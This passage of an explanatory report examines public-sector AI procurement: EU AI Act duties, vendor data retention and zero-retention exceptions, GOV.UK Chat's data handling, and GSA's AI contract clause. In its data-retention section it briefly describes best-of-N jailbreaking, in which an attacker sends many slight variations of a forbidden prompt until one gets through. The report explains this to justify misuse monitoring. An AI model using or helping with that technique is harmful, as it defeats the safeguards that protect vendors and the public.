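The refund was about 22% of the contract's original value. Deloitte's letters carry a notice that an approved professional standards scheme limits its liability, but the department did not have to test that limit because it was asking for part of a fee back, not damages. The department dealt only with Deloitte, and the released letters mention no claim against OpenAI or Microsoft, whose technology the firm had used. The department also had unusually clear evidence, since anyone can check whether a book exists. An agency that wanted a refund for its benefits assistant would need the record of the conversation, the guidance in force that day and a contract that made accuracy a condition of payment.

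### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

Contract and negligence law mostly apply after something has gone wrong, whereas the EU's AI Act sets duties in advance, according to each organisation's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An agency that buys a finished product is normally a deployer, but one that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name can be a provider from the start.

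Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, design it so people can oversee it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. An assistant that only explained deadlines would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would do little for the claimant in the example.

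*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the deployer's duties. An agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using the system. Public authorities must also check that the system is in an EU database and may not use it if it isn't.

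Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most high-risk systems of the kinds listed in the Act. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. Recital 96 extends this to private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare or housing.

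An agency can become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An agency that bought a general chatbot for drafting letters and began using it to assess benefit claims would take on the provider's duties for that use. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the agency targeted access for testing.

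But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A company could therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave the agency with all the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. Another part of the article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including AI models, to have a written agreement on information and technical access. This helps an agency whose supplier is willing to support the use, but it probably cannot force an unwilling supplier to take part.

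None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The same law introduced fines for companies that breach the new duties to cooperate. Systems already in use before the start date generally don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduced a benefits system in November 2027 and left its design unchanged could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply.

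### What a human reviewer can see

Governments often respond to worries about AI errors by saying that a human remains responsible. This is usually legally correct, but its value as a safeguard depends on what that person can see and has time to check. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had been trained to check AI output against source materials, and that their review had corrected some errors and missed others. Invented books are among the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer only has to look for the book.

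A caseworker who approved the benefits assistant's answers would have a harder job. The caseworker could open the linked page and catch a date that Claude or another model had made up. But the screen would not show a newer page that the search had missed, or an exception that the answer left out. The caseworker also might not know that the developer had changed the model the week before, or that another claimant had received a different answer to the same question. Checking 200 answers at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours.

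Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that agencies often leave the design of human oversight to their suppliers. A poor interface or excessive time pressure may then make the controls unusable, and officials can become "passive verifiers" of the system's output. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests, so it explains how oversight could fail but not how often it does. It proposes that agencies specify the controls when they buy. For example, a contract could require the system to let officials override every recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, adds that a vendor's later changes to a model can undermine commitments it made in the contract. Such changes may also make a reviewer's knowledge of the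 system's weaknesses out of date.

With GOV.UK Chat, the only human reviewer is the member of the public who asked, and they are unlikely to notice a missing exception to a rule they have never read. When an official signs off instead, that official may be blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Article 26 of the AI Act helps prevent this by requiring that overseers have authority and support as well as training. They would also need to know how the system tends to fail, and the developer is often best placed to tell them.

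## What happens to the data

When an AI benefits assistant gives a claimant the wrong deadline, the agency needs a record of the conversation to find out why. That record may also describe the claimant's illness or debts, which is a good reason to delete it soon. The way the agency accesses the model mostly determines how long the record is kept and who can read it.

An official can open a consumer account on a company's website, with or without permission. An agency can buy a business product such as ChatGPT Enterprise, pay to use the developer's programming interface (API) so its own software can send prompts, or call a model inside its own cloud account, as GDS does for GOV.UK Chat through Amazon Bedrock.

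### From the keyboard to the log

On all these routes, software encrypts the prompt on its way to the model, so an eavesdropper on the network can't read it. But the computers that run the model have to decrypt the prompt to process it, and whoever operates them could in principle read it. For consumer accounts and most business products, the operator is the developer or a cloud company working for it. On Bedrock, the operator is Amazon, and the developer normally receives nothing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design, meant to prevent even Amazon's staff from accessing the data, with exceptions for misuse checks.

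Web searches in Claude for Government send text outside the secure zone that the US government has authorised. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, Claude first rewrites each query to remove identifying details, and by default the official approves the exact wording. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the federal version of ChatGPT uses OpenAI's stored copies of web pages instead of live searches, and that these copies may be out of date.

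The routes also differ in where logs are stored. An agency using Bedrock can record every prompt and reply in its own storage, where, according to AWS, neither Amazon nor the model's developer can see them. OpenAI stores ChatGPT Enterprise conversations under a retention policy for the agency's workspace. Claude for Government stores transcripts only on the official's computer. Anthropic's service records details of each request but not its content, so Anthropic has no text to lose or misuse. But because the chat history exists on a single machine, an agency that must keep it as a public record has to arrange its own backups.

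### Misuse checks and the people who can read flagged text

Vendors check prompts for signs of misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack, mostly using classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, replies and classifier results in monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same standard period for its API.

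In June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day data retention compulsory for its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable series, even for organisations whose prompts it had not previously kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that checks each prompt and then discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when a classifier flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

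For a while, this policy removed the main privacy advantage of using a model through one's own cloud account. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. With every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside Amazon's systems. Security analysts at Securosis complained that Amazon had turned from a neutral broker into a "passthrough". According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps the Fable data itself for up to 30 days, its own staff may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it.

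GOV.UK Chat's record from October 2025 lists Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that the change did not affect. If GDS had switched to Fable 5 that June, its published assurance that "no data is sent to Anthropic" would have become false. Someone would first have had to change a setting, because Bedrock blocks requests to models that keep data unless the customer's account allows it. An agency can also lock that setting for all its teams, so that an engineer who wants a better model can't change the privacy terms on their own.

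### "Zero data retention" and its exceptions

The strongest promise vendors make is zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it to mean that the company "does not store customer prompts or responses at rest" after returning the reply. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same promise. Each company offers it only to customers it approves.

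Anthropic may still keep text if the law requires it or if its automated systems flag it, and can hold flagged prompts and replies for up to two years. This exception probably matters more to some public bodies than to most businesses. A fraud unit that pastes in scam emails, or a public laboratory that asks about pathogens, is more likely to set off a classifier than an accounts office is. OpenAI's main exception is narrower. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them, because US law requires companies to report such material. But OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for a given model, after written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent a severe risk, its staff may read flagged text.

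The promise also covers fewer products than its name suggests. Anthropic's version excludes the Claude Enterprise chat interface, stored files, batch requests and, unless the company agrees otherwise, the Fable and Mythos models. A developer at an agency could therefore lose the promise's protection by uploading a file, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block this. In its terms for Claude for Government, Anthropic promises not to retain customers' requests, but its policy for its newest models requires 30 days of storage on every platform that offers them. An agency that wants those models should get written confirmation of which rule applies.

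Both companies are now trying to detect patterns of misuse without holding the text themselves. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, analyses text that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys held by the customer. OpenAI receives only a signal of a problem's type and severity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that can keep the text in the customer's cloud account and send any flags to the customer's own staff. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with full zero retention, but only through 31 December 2026. These designs reduce what the vendor can see, but someone still keeps the text, so an agency that adopts one has a new store of sensitive conversations to protect.

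The rules on training are simpler, at least for paying organisations. OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and it makes the same commitment for ChatGPT Enterprise. Anthropic also requires express permission. Consumer accounts are riskier, because OpenAI may train on those conversations unless the user turns the option off. Defra's *ChatGPT*, written for use in government, explains where to find this setting. Deleting a stored conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

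The usual terms on each route are as follows:

| | Consumer account | Business contract with the developer | Model in the agency's own Bedrock account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Developer | Developer | Amazon |
| Who may review flagged text | Developer's staff | Developer's staff, with limits for approved customers | Amazon's staff, for some models |
| How long the vendor keeps text | Usually until the user deletes it, plus about 30 days | API: up to 30 days. Chat products: as the agency's policy sets | Nothing for most models, up to 30 days for some newer ones |
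| Use in training | Possible, depending on the user's settings | Only if the agency agrees | None |
| Who can delete the main record | The individual official | The agency, subject to the vendor's exceptions | The agency |

### What GOV.UK Chat keeps

An agency can keep a lot of data even when the developer keeps none. GOV.UK Chat first checks each question for patterns that look like phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. If the question passes, GOV.UK Chat stores it in a database on Amazon's servers and then sends it to the models.

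Suppose a parent types, "My son Daniel has epilepsy and his school has excluded him." The filter for personal data finds no matching pattern, so the application stores the sentence and passes it to Claude. The Government Digital Service (GDS) also analyses questions and answers in BigQuery, a Google database service. A later check should stop Claude from repeating personal details in its answer, but nothing in the published design removes them from the stored question. GDS warns that the system will process any personal data the filter misses. Under the terms of use, the parent has agreed not to enter such data, which is a lot to ask of people who want help with their own circumstances.

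The Government Digital Service keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. Members of its AI team can read them if they have permission. Users can clear their history from their phones, but the server copy stays for the full 12 months. A code tied to the user's sign-in links each person's conversations, so the stored questions are not truly anonymous even when they contain no names.

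The Government Digital Service's October 2025 privacy notice gives the user's consent as the legal basis for all this. Health information needs an additional legal ground under UK law. The notice gives one for sensitive data that appears on GOV.UK pages but none for sensitive data that users type. It also cites the wrong paragraph of the law for the "public task" basis it uses for the web pages. These may only be drafting mistakes, but the notice is the public's main source for why the government is allowed to hold their questions.

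GOV.UK Chat holds fairly little data compared with some local services. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Virtual Assistant and live chat* lists names, phone numbers, email addresses and, in some cases, full transcripts among the data the council can hold. AI also rates live chats as positive, neutral or negative, and the council stores the rating. A council may need contact details to follow up an enquiry, while GOV.UK Chat only gives information.

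### Controllers, processors and the Microsoft 365 case

European and UK data law puts the main duties on the controller, which for GOV.UK Chat is DSIT. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, under a written contract and documented instructions from the controller. If a processor uses the data for its own purposes, it legally counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

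Amazon and Google are DSIT's data processors for GOV.UK Chat. Anthropic is not a processor as long as it receives no data. A product's name doesn't reliably show which company is the processor. An agency that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has Amazon as its processor, but an agency that buys "Claude Platform on AWS" has Anthropic.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions, examined how these roles worked when the European Commission used Microsoft 365, a standard office software package. In March 2024 it found that the Commission had broken the data protection rules for EU institutions. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect or for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to ensure adequate protection for data sent outside the European Economic Area. The supervisor gave it until 9 December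 2024 to fix these problems and to stop transfers to countries whose data laws the EU had not approved. Both the Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court.

The supervisor closed the case in July 2025. By then the Commission had specified the types of data processed and the purposes, restricted transfers to particular countries and recipients, and agreed stricter terms with Microsoft on disclosing data to authorities. The case concerned office software, but an agency that buys an AI product has the same duties. The supervisor took action against the customer, even though the supplier had written much of the standard contract. The Commission is one of Europe's most powerful customers and still needed 16 months after the ruling to fix the problems, so a town council would probably struggle to negotiate similar terms alone.

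### What FedRAMP authorisation does not test

US federal agencies rely heavily on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to judge whether a cloud service is secure. The service must meet security requirements, such as those for access, encryption and responding to break-ins, and an assessor normally checks the evidence. The requirements are set at three levels, Low, Moderate and High, according to how much harm a breach could do. Agencies can reuse the results, but each still decides for itself whether to allow the service.

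Claude for Government is authorised at the High level. OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API in April, through a newer, more automated process called FedRAMP 20x. The announcement came more than eight months after GSA began offering ChatGPT Enterprise to every agency for a dollar.

Anthropic tells public-sector customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and that models are software components without their own authorisation. FedRAMP does not test whether a model's answers are accurate or fair, so a vendor can add a new model to an authorised service without such a test.

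FedRAMP authorisation doesn't determine how long a vendor keeps conversations. OpenAI advises agencies that FedRAMP does not require deletion after 30 days and that each agency's own workspace policy applies. Authorisation also can't stop an official from pasting a file into a secure service when the file shouldn't be there. GAO has warned that without more direction on privacy, agencies' use of AI is more likely to disclose sensitive data.

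### Where data is stored and whose law reaches it

Vendors often offer data residency, a promise to store data in a chosen country or region, but the promise may not cover processing. OpenAI offers storage but not processing in the UK, so it may process a British agency's prompts, and store them temporarily, in another country. GOV.UK Chat, a British service, sends users' questions to Amazon data centres in the EU.

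Even when data stays in the chosen country, a foreign government may be able to demand it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or other valid order can require a communications or cloud company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored. Congress passed the law during a dispute over emails Microsoft held in Ireland. A company can challenge an order, but not simply because the data is abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French data to US authorities without France's approval. He added that this had never happened.

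When Singapore's government faced the same question about citizens' data held by international vendors, its digital ministry, MDDI, listed non-retention, encryption, access controls and sometimes data residency as safeguards. Non-retention is the strongest of these, since a company cannot hand over text it no longer has. Encryption helps if only the agency holds the key, though the model still has to process readable text. Residency by itself does little against an order under the CLOUD Act, because the law's reach depends on who controls the data.

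### The New York Times preservation order

Courts can also override a vendor's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise delete, because they might be evidence. The order covered conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy commitments, but Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, upheld the order in June.

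The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to API customers unless they had zero data retention. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. A business contract was therefore not enough to protect an agency. If an agency used the API on ordinary terms and expected OpenAI to delete its prompts after 30 days, the company would still have kept the outputs indefinitely for a lawsuit that did not involve the agency.

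Zero retention gave more dependable protection than an Enterprise subscription because it left OpenAI with no stored text to preserve. OpenAI did store Enterprise customers' conversations, and was spared from having to preserve them only because the court excluded them. Another judge might decide differently.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but the company had to keep the data it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

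### What usage records reveal

A vendor that stores no prompts still holds a good deal of information about its customers. OpenAI's data residency promise does not cover "system data", its term for account details, usage statistics, billing records and similar information that does not include the customer's text. OpenAI may therefore store this data outside the region an agency has chosen. Anthropic exempts some usage statistics from its zero-retention agreements and still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under them.

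Usage records can reveal what an agency is working on, even if the vendor never reads the prompts or has deleted them. Suppose the mergers team at a competition regulator usually sends a few dozen short prompts a day, then sends 900 long ones in one weekend. The vendor could guess that a large case has arrived and, if it has an interest in that market, might guess which one. Classifier results can reveal even more, since a run of biology warnings from one small office suggests what its staff are working on.

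Usage records also have commercial value. Agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude by the token, so the vendor has to measure how much they use. When a contract is up for renewal, the vendor can see which customers have come to depend on its product. An agency can limit what the vendor learns. Claude for Government turns off the error and usage reports that the user's computer would normally send to Anthropic, though the service still records metadata about each request. An agency could also route many teams' prompts through one shared account so that the vendor sees only the total, but the agency would then need its own records to investigate misuse.

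### Privacy International's objections

*From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (May 2026), by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, argues that governments are adopting AI before the public can find out how these systems store and process people's data. It calls for a higher standard of privacy in essential public services, since people often cannot choose another provider. It also criticises the lack of standard guidelines for government use of AI. According to the group, DSIT officials call their work with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf.

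DSIT publishes more than the group's criticism might suggest. GOV.UK Chat's transparency record and privacy notice list the companies involved, the model, the storage period and the people with access. Vendors also publish long, detailed retention terms. In the United States, GSA's new agreement with OpenAI includes the government's own AI terms, which GSA presents as a safeguard for government data.

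But these are mostly the agencies' and companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Some are also incomplete. DSIT runs Minute, a tool that transcribes civil servants' meetings, and names Microsoft, ElevenLabs and Google as processors that may act only on the department's instructions. The published notice still contained a drafting note to confirm which Google service and region the tool used, so people recorded in those meetings could not have learned from it where Google was processing their words.

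## What the contract has to say

A term in a negotiated contract is harder to change than a retention policy on a vendor's website, which the vendor can revise, as Anthropic did for its newest models in June 2026. In the United States, the most detailed set of such contract terms for AI is clause 552.239-7001 of the GSAR, the General Services Administration's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and governs how companies handle government data in large language models.

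In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-22, which requires agencies to put certain terms into their AI contracts, including a ban on training commercial models with an agency's non-public data unless the agency consents. GSA drafted its clause under that memo, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), dates the first draft to January 2026. GSA published two more drafts, in March and June, before settling the text at the end of September.

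### Which purchases the clause covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agent, or a document or productivity tool in which a language model is a material feature. It applies only if government data also goes into the model or comes out of it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause as "self-deleting" in other cases, meaning that it drops out of the contract automatically, for example when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems.

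These limits exclude a lot of government AI. Nine of the 13 acquisitions that GAO examined closely in its 2026 study, including airport face matching, involved no generative AI, so the clause would not cover them. It also would not normally cover a consultant who used AI to help write a report, as Deloitte's staff did in Australia, unless the contracting officer (the official who signs and manages the contract) specified otherwise. The chatbot that came as an extra with GSA's maintenance software is a borderline case, because the parties could argue about whether it was a material feature.

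### Ownership, training and "government usage context"

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contains the fullest published statement of who owns what. The government would own its "data inputs", such as prompts, documents and standing instructions, and its "data outputs", such as answers and analyses. It would also own "custom developments", including a copy of the model fine-tuned for an agency. The vendor would keep the underlying model.

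The final clause uses the same categories but narrows outputs to exclude the vendor's "background data", meaning reference material or other intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the vendor developed independently. So if a legal publisher's AI assistant quotes the publisher's own commentary in an answer, the agency doesn't acquire the commentary.

The vendor may use government data to perform the contract but not to train or improve models for other customers. This restriction adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic already promise customers who buy on business terms. It matters more with a smaller vendor that has made no such promise. The March draft also barred vendors from using government data to inform their marketing, sales or business strategy.

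It is harder to decide whether a vendor's usage records count as government data. A token count for one request reveals almost nothing, and the vendor needs it for billing. But many counts together can reveal a big case, as with the mergers team that sent 900 long prompts in one weekend. The March draft exempted technical data such as token counts only if it contained no "government usage context", which GSA did not define.

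At a listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, proposed a test that asks whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from many records even if no single record showed it. GSA adopted a very similar test. Its final definition of government usage context covers a record, or a set of records, that exists because the government used the model and that either reveals how the government works or reasonably supports a "material inference" about its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

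The records of the mergers team's weekend would probably meet this test, although neither the number of prompts nor the time of any single prompt is sensitive on its own. A vendor could still argue that an inference was not material. The vendor would also have to assess its records in combination, which is much harder than marking individual log fields as sensitive.

### Which companies the clause binds

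Software often requires users to click "I agree" before they can use a new feature. The final clause overrides any conflicting click-through terms, company policies or terms of service, so an official who clicks "I agree" can't accidentally waive the ban on training.

This protects the agency against the company that signed the contract. To cover that company's subcontractors, GSA relies on flowdown, the duty to repeat contract terms in subcontracts. The contractor must pass the clause to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors a language model that processes government data for the contract. It must use "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors, and it must show its compliance through the flowed-down terms, written attestations from the subcontractors and a record of its checks.

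The June draft assigned duties by role, with separate definitions for developers, service providers, integrators and operators. BSA, a trade group for software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers. It argued that service providers probably couldn't comply without building custom systems for the government. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, wanted duties to "follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Each proposal would have put more of the burden on others.

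GSA chose the approach Nvidia favoured. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. This makes sense for privacy, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it. It works less well for the quality of the model. When an agency's contractor uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock in the usual way, Amazon handles the data and Anthropic receives none, so Anthropic would apparently have no obligations under the clause, even though it knows the most about how Claude has changed.

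### Notices, tests and the right to stop

If the contractor commits a material violation of the clause, it must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. It has seven calendar days to report a change to the model that materially increases bias, weakens its safeguards, or makes it less truthful or less capable. The notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the contractor found.

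The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not advance warning, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. If a developer altered a model on 1 January and the contractor noticed on 1 March that its answers had become less reliable, a notice on 8 March would be on time. Officials would by then have used the worse model for more than nine weeks. A contractor that never tests its product might never identify a problem, so the rule benefits firms that check less carefully.

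Agencies get more warning when a contractor replaces a model outright. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one.

The government can also run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools. FEMA lacked such a right for its disaster-planning tool. However, the clause helps only agencies that have tests to run. Zava makes a similar point about evaluation windows, which simply run out if there are no tests.

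For systems that work in several steps, another paragraph requires a summary of the actions the system recorded, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. If a benefits assistant gave a claimant the wrong deadline, this summary could show whether the search had found the right page, but not why the model misread it. The clause includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

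An agency that loses confidence in a model may suspend its use at any time. How much revenue the vendor loses depends on the pricing. Under the token-priced OpenAI and Anthropic deals, an agency that stops sending prompts also stops running up charges. An agency that has paid a flat annual fee may get nothing back unless its contract provides for a refund.

If the agency ends the contract because of the vendor's failure, the vendor can also owe decommissioning costs, meaning the cost of shutting the system down. The final clause caps these at 25% of the affected order. The agency could recover up to $50,000 on a $200,000 order, but less than 12 cents on one of the 47-cent Gemini orders. The cap gives agencies almost no protection on the cheapest deals, where they have the least bargaining power, though it may protect small firms from ruinous claims.

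### How the drafts changed

GSA published the March draft soon after the government's public break with Anthropic over limits on military use, as the law firm Burr & Forman noted in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also required that the system "must not refuse" a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The main changes since then are as follows:

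| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems of all kinds | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, with contractors' internal use excluded |
| Licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Narrower licence | The March licence is gone |
| Political bias | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Principles kept | List of principles removed, "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
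| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening based on risk | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for some open models |
| Other companies in the chain | Contractor answers for every provider | Duties depend on role | Duties depend on handling government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

Contractors pushed for most of the narrowing. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, objected to the March ban on foreign components. It argued that the ban would exclude broad classes of useful software even when all the data stayed in a secure environment. It also warned that foreign regulators could cite the rule to justify restrictions on American exporters. In its August comments, the Professional Services Council, another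 contractors' group, welcomed the narrower licence and the shift to risk-based screening (PSC, 2026).

Civil liberties groups and technology companies both objected to the political-bias terms, for partly different reasons. The March draft banned "ideological dogmas" and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. The ban stemmed from a 2025 executive order requiring agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other groups listed the requirement as a key concern in a joint letter. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also had "major issues" with it, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

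Tillipman greeted the removal of most of this language with "Hallelujah", which Will (2026) used as a headline. She thinks the changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. However, the executive order still stands, and traces of it remain in the clause. A contractor must document, on request, how it tests for compliance with the principles, even though GSA has deleted the list of them.

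The government also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know what that phrase means. She fears it could become a pretext for refusing to work with a company whose model produces content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT worries that even "objectivity" leaves officials some room to press a vendor, though he considers the final text much less open to political abuse than the drafts. Neither critic could cite a case in October, when the clause had not yet taken effect. Still, such pressure would be easy to apply, because the government could test and suspend at any time, with factors "determined by the Government".

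Industry's remaining complaint, as recorded by the law firm Alston & Bird, is that the June draft overrode standard commercial licences and might conflict with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, a 1994 law that favours buying commercial products on ordinary commercial terms. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. These objections have some force, since agencies would be worse off if few companies were willing to sell to them. But agencies often need protection from ordinary commercial terms, and OpenAI has accepted the government's own AI terms in its new agreement with GSA.

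### A deviation, for now

GSA issued the clause in memo RGO-2026-01 as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its existing rules for a whole category of contracts. It has not yet made the clause a permanent regulation. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. They can also choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in an update to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

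The deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. GSA has given no dates. A later administration could therefore withdraw the clause quickly, although contracts that already contain it would keep it until the parties changed them.

The clause is part of GSA's rules, so it does not automatically cover other departments' purchases under their own contracts. The Pentagon's four "other transaction" agreements with AI companies, for example, contain whatever data terms the two sides negotiated.

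### A small firm in the middle

A hypothetical firm of 15 people sells a tool that summarises grant applications. An agency orders the tool through the GSA schedule for $200,000 a year. The tool sends each application to a large developer's model, and the firm pays the developer about $30,000 a year for API access. The firm accepted the developer's standard terms online and has no power to change them.

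The clause applies, because the tool depends on the model and the applications are government data. The developer processes those applications, so it counts as a subcontractor, and the firm must pass the clause on to it. But the developer can refuse. The clause's precedence over click-through terms does not solve this, because the developer has not signed the government's contract. The developer's terms still bind the firm, which has now promised the agency things it can't make the developer do.

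The firm can meet some of the duties easily. It can pass on the developer's standard promise not to train on business customers' data. The firm's own software finds the relevant passages in each application, so the firm can log them and show the agency the log. It can also let the agency test the tool, although every test uses tokens that the firm has to buy.

Deletion is harder because the developer's misuse logs may still hold some government data when the contract ends. The clause requires that data to be permanently deleted, including backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The firm could apply for zero data retention, though it might not qualify, or use the model through a cloud host that keeps no text. The host would then be the subcontractor, and the firm would have to ask a much bigger company to accept the clause.

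Above all, the firm depends on the developer for news of changes. If the developer weakens a safeguard without telling anyone, the firm can find out only through its own tests. It also can't give 72 hours' notice of a violation by the developer if it hasn't heard about it. GSA recognised part of this problem. When another company controls a model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the replacement.

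If the agency terminates the order because of the firm's failure, the firm could owe up to $50,000 in decommissioning costs. Even if the developer caused the failure and broke its own terms, a liability cap of one year's fees would limit the firm's claim to $30,000. If the developer kept to its terms, the firm would probably get nothing. The firm therefore carries a risk that it cannot control or fully pass on to the developer.

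The firm may be able to defend its vetting by citing "best efforts" if it can show that it asked the right questions and kept a record of the answers. That defence is weaker for the flowdown itself, because the flowdown is mandatory. The most likely solution is for large developers and cloud hosts to publish a standard government version of their terms, which small firms can then accept with a click. Until they do, the clause favours companies that are big enough to negotiate or that own the model they sell.

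Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, so a contractor using one may have no contract with the developer in which to put any terms. PSC called flowdown to these developers unworkable. The final clause excuses contractors from passing on the foreign-control rules when they use fully open models, whose code and training data are also public, or other open-source components. The exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public, including many of the best-known "open" models.

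### Model clauses in Europe and Australia

European agencies can use the EU model contractual clauses for AI. A group of public procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, updated them in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. They do not cover matters such as price, liability and intellectual property, so an agency attaches them to a main agreement that does.

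The full version commits the supplier to many of the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. An agency that uses the clauses now can therefore obtain by contract much of what the Act will not require until December 2027 at the earliest. The supplier must also help the agency explain to an individual how the system reached a particular result, including the main factors and what would have had to be different for the result to change.

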